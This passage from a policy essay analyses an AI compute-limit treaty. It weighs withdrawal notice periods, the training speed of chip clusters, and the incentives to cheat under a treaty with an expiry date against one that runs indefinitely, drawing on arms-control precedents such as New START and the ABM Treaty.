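If both sides take equally long to train a model, their training times cancel out. With a four-month notice period and a four-month building time, the member would have to detect the construction immediately just to finish at the same time. If detection took two months, the member would finish two months behind. With a building time of 12 months, it could take almost eight months to detect the construction and still finish first. A four-month notice period is therefore short enough against a typical giant site but leaves no margin against the fastest builder.

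The result also depends on the size of the limit. Finke assumes a limit so high that reaching it would take a large new data centre. Under the 2025 draft's much lower limit, 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, and an outsider could install that many in an existing building. No realistic notice period would be short enough to keep a member ahead of that outsider.

The other members, by contrast, want as much warning as possible before a state leaves. A leading AI power would already have its data centres, and with 100,000 H100s it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations within 12 days of leaving. Its main rival could protect itself by giving notice on the same day, but that would end the agreement for both.

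The 2025 draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must surrender or disable its AI chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. This would reassure the states that stayed, but it would make leaving pointless for a government that wanted to overtake an outsider. It might also be impossible to enforce, since a great power that decided to leave would be very unlikely to hand over its chips first. The members could avoid part of the problem by raising the limit for everyone once they confirmed that an outsider was close to it, so that no member had to leave to respond.

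### Permanent or temporary limits

The 2025 draft has no expiry date. Its drafters want the limits to remain until researchers have shown for years that they can make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and until governments can control misuse. They expect this could take decades. They think a five-year halt might reduce the danger a good deal but could be too short. They also object that if companies and armed forces were sure when the limits would lapse, they could spend the last years preparing to race. Finke accepts this objection to fixed terms.

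An approaching end also makes cheating more tempting. In the earlier example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, an indefinite agreement saved the two states 1.7 by avoiding a conflict, and the monitor needed to detect 26% of unfinished attempts to arm. If both sides are certain that the agreement will end in n periods and that a conflict will follow, the remaining saving is only

**1.7 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)**

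To deter cheating with ten periods left in the agreement, the monitor would need to detect about 53% of attempts. With five left, it would need to detect about 99%. With four or fewer, even perfect detection would not deter cheating, because the cheater would have too little to lose. The effect would be much smaller if both sides expected to renew the agreement.

Supporters of temporary limits can answer that a permanent one may never get enough signatures. A state that expects to catch up will not want to fix its present position forever, and a state that expects large benefits from AI will want to know when it can have them. The parties may also have set the limit at the wrong level. A government without a lawful way out may cheat or leave, even if it promised to stay in permanently. The treaty limiting missile defences had no expiry date, but the United States left it in 2002 because it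 wanted defences against terrorists and smaller states.

Nearly every treaty lets its members leave, so in practice an expiry date changes who has to act. Without one, a state that wants to end a limit must give notice and take the blame, whereas with one, a state that wants to keep the limit must persuade the others. New START shows the risk of an expiry date, since the United States and Russia extended it once, for five years, but never replaced it. Expiry dates can also weaken an agreement long before they arrive, as those in the 2015 Iran agreement did.

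The parties could reduce both problems by renewing early. If they signed for ten years and met every two years to restore the full term, a failed meeting would still leave eight years before the agreement ended. They could also revise the number of permitted operations at each meeting, because that number becomes outdated quickly. A ban on letting software launch nuclear weapons would not need an expiry date, since its meaning doesn't depend on how much computation a good model requires.
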